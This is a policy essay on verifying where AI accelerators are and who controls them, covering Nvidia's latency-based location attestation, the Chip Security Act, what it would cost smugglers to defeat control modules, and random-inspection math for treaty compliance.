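3. Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs also provide cryptographic attestation of their identity and configuration. The older Hopper generation works with the software but lacks this feature, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).
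4. The software estimates the GPU's location. Before the release, an Nvidia official told reporters that it would use communication delays to Nvidia's servers, as TRT World reported.
5. During an audit, the operator uses the results to show the Commerce Department which GPUs it has and where.

The delay check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a challenge to the GPU and times the signed reply. Shanghai is about 3,700 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip, and about 37 through optical fiber. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the GPU cannot be in Shanghai. A slower reply is only weak evidence that the GPU is elsewhere, because network congestion could also have caused the delay.

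Landmarks are cheap compared with the hardware they check. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is more than the estimate Ansari cites, but renting ordinary cloud servers, as a demonstration with H100s did, could reduce the cost.

An owner can switch off or alter the agent but cannot forge a GPU's signature without its private key. The software should therefore work well for confirming that an honest customer still has its GPUs. It is much less useful for finding stolen ones, because a smuggler won't install it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock on its own.

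Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, assumes that Nvidia could notice chips in forbidden regions, whereas Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. In either case, a GPU without the monitoring agent never appears in the system.

An auditor would have to look for missing GPUs. If sales records list 1,000 GPUs for a customer and the auditor can verify the identity and location of only 900, the customer has to account for the other 100. This works only if the sales records are complete, the customer still exists, and the software covers a large share of GPUs. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Even if each counted as five H100s, that would be about 3 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for January 2026.

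TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply with the announced requirement, and TecnoAndroid reports that the company set no start date. Nvidia could refuse to sell more GPUs to customers who don't comply. That would matter to a growing cloud company but hardly to a shell company planning a single shipment.

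### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these checks into law. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources said the text had changed little, but congressional leaders had not yet released it. The Act had not yet become law, but it was likely to because Congress had passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

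The latest full text is an amendment to the defense bill from June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has diverted a chip to a country such as China. The amendment lists several options:

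- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all its chips
- location checks that measure the delay to a landmark server
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that Commerce finds convincing

A control module or BMC agent could qualify under the last option, but the law would not require one. The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that restricts where a chip works, a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The Act does not direct Commerce to apply its rules to chips in the United States, so it would not help enforce domestic limits on AI training.

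The June amendment is weaker than the committee's March text in at least one respect. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required the final rule to make companies report chips they could not account for, including cases of tampering. Under the June amendment, the final rule only "may include" this duty. Commerce may also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but does not have to. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the record should be mandatory. The Shanghai case supports this, because the rack's serial number was useful only once someone compared it with sales records.

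### Would hardware outside the chip have done better?

Four of the seven controls would have made little difference to the Gigabyte rack. Network taps and bandwidth limits between servers are part of the data center, so they would have stayed in Malaysia. A power cap would at most have slowed the rack down. Governed network cards could have traveled with the rack, but its 72 accelerators could have worked together over NVLink without them.

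A BMC agent or control module would have done somewhat better. Gigabyte could have installed either before shipping, so the smugglers would not have received an unprotected rack. Once in Shanghai, the rack would have stopped reporting or reported from the wrong place, and it would have shut down when its permit expired. But the buyer could have put ordinary modules in the rack's 18 compute trays. At 15 minutes per tray, this would have taken one technician four and a half hours.

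The main benefit would have been an earlier warning, because with monthly permits investigators might have noticed the missing reports within weeks of the move. But Fleet Intelligence could have given much the same warning without new hardware if the export license had required the Malaysian customer to run it. An outside hardware control has a clear advantage over host software only if the server won't work without the control. To keep that advantage after someone replaces the module, the control would need an enclosure or a pairing with the accelerators.

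Nvidia's firmware would have been harder to avoid. Switches that required a permit could have split the rack into separate trays. A permit check in the GPUs themselves could have stopped the rack completely, but that would be a control on the die.

Signed reports would also help against replicas. An inspector could send each server a random challenge and check the signatures from its module and GPUs, which a dummy with a stolen label could not produce itself. The dummy might forward the challenge to the real server in China, but this would add a delay of at least 25 milliseconds, which could reveal the forwarding if normal signing times varied by less than that.

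### The cost of removal

A smuggler compares the cost of removing a control with the profit on the server. The table illustrates this comparison using assumed removal costs. Its server price of $186,000 is four times the average cost per accelerator of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. That average includes the building, so the servers alone would cost less.

| What the smuggler has to do | Assumed cost per server | Share of $186,000 |
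|---|---|---|
| Install an ordinary control module | $600 | 0.3% |
| Install four ordinary network cards | $8,100 | 4% |
| Open a tamper-responsive enclosure, with a 20% risk of destroying the server | $47,200 | 25% |

If Chinese buyers paid 30 percent above the normal price, the smuggler would have $55,800 per server to cover extra costs. Getting past a module or network card would barely reduce the profit. Even getting past the enclosure would leave $8,600, although the risk of destroying expensive hardware might discourage some smugglers.

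A control is less of a deterrent to large shipments, because the cost of defeating it can be spread over more servers. Suppose a workaround costs $5 million to develop and then works on every server. Spread over ten servers, that is $500,000 each, far more than a server is worth. Spread over 2,500 servers, enough for the 10,000 GPUs in Grunewald's largest shipments, it is $2,000 each, or about 1 percent of a server's price. A control is therefore much stronger if each device has its own key and an attacker has to break into each one separately.

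Better figures may come from Huizenga's amendment, which would require Commerce to estimate, within two years, how much it would cost to circumvent at scale the methods Commerce examines.

### States that cheat secretly

A state bound by a treaty can use the same methods as a company or a smuggler, and it can also order its own manufacturers to help. But even if it could defeat any single enclosure, it would struggle to tamper with many of them unnoticed.

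Random inspections take advantage of that difficulty. The formula for scanning modules works for whole servers too, where *f* is the fraction altered, *n* the number inspected at random and *p* the chance of finding at least one altered server:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The number of inspections needed depends very little on fleet size, so 300 inspections are about as effective for 250,000 servers as for 25,000.

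| Altered servers among 25,000 | Accelerators in them | Chance of detection with 300 inspections | Time to reach 10^25 operations with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.1%) | 100 | 26% | 8 years |
| 250 (1%) | 1,000 | 95% | 290 days |
| 2,500 (10%) | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 days |

The last column assumes that the H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed. At that speed, a violation small enough to escape 300 inspections would take years to reach the EU's threshold, although it might be enough to fine-tune an existing model.

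Inspectors would not need to check all 300 servers at once. If 250 servers were altered, checking 50 at random would have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one. If inspectors did this every month for the roughly nine months of training, and the servers stayed altered, the chance would rise to about 99 percent.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognize every altered server they check. If they recognized only half, 300 inspections would have a 78 percent chance of success, and getting back to 95 percent would take about 600.

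It also assumes that the state cannot prepare for the visit. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for calling its inspections "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. An operator with enough warning could reinstall the approved control modules before the inspection, and *p* would then fall almost to zero however many servers the inspectors checked.

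The most serious gap is hardware that inspectors don't know about. If a state keeps every declared server intact and trains a model in a secret data center, *f* is zero and inspections of the declared sites will find nothing. With one smuggled shipment of 10,000 H100-class GPUs, the state could reach the threshold in about a month. A treaty would therefore depend on a reliable register of accelerators, so smuggling matters for arms control as well as export policy.

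For the declared sites, network taps are the strongest of the seven controls because they do not depend on the state's own accelerators or firmware. Control modules and governed network cards could remain effective behind seals, and inspectors could enforce a bandwidth limit by checking that each rack has only one slow cable. A BMC agent would be a poor choice because BMC firmware has a weak security record. Controls from the state's own manufacturers would be no better, since the state could order those companies to sign altered code. Power caps would add little, although meters could help verify an agreed pause.

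### Tamper evidence and open defiance

Nuclear inspection provides the best argument for Ansari's standard. Inspectors count material, seal equipment and install cameras, but they cannot stop governments from removing the seals. Inspection deters them from doing so because other countries will find out and may impose sanctions or end their own restraint.

North Korea shows the limits of that approach. The inspection system alerted other governments immediately when North Korea removed seals and expelled inspectors in December 2002, but they did not manage to prevent its first nuclear weapon test nearly four years later, in October 2006.

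AI hardware could provide much less warning than plutonium, because a state with plutonium still has to build a weapon, whereas accelerators are useful as soon as someone removes the controls. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need 2.9 days for a run of 10^25 operations, 29 days for 10^26 and 290 days for 10^27. If other governments needed a month to respond, they could interrupt only the 10^27 run. If the state already had a model and used it for a forbidden purpose, they would get no warning beforehand.

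Without an enclosure or pairing, none of the seven controls would stop a state that openly defied them. Removing them would delay the state by days, or longer if it had to wait for spare parts. A permit check in the GPU firmware could stop the accelerators if someone outside the country had to renew the permits, but the firmware would have to withstand attacks by the state's best engineers.

Petrie and Aarne are right that guarantees about future use require disablement. But governments would be least willing to accept disablement in the cases where it matters most. A device that can shut down a defiant state's data centers can also shut down a compliant state's, after a false alarm or on a rival's orders. China already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain such a function. Governments can agree on tamper evidence more easily. It is enough for rules about very large training runs if other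 governments can respond within weeks, but it is too weak for rules that a state could break and benefit from within a few days.

Disablement also has to work against a state that has prepared for it. A state planning to leave a treaty could study a few protected servers in a laboratory until it found a general way to prevent disablement, then use it everywhere on the day it left. Secretly taking servers for study would itself violate the treaty, but random inspections would probably miss such a small violation.
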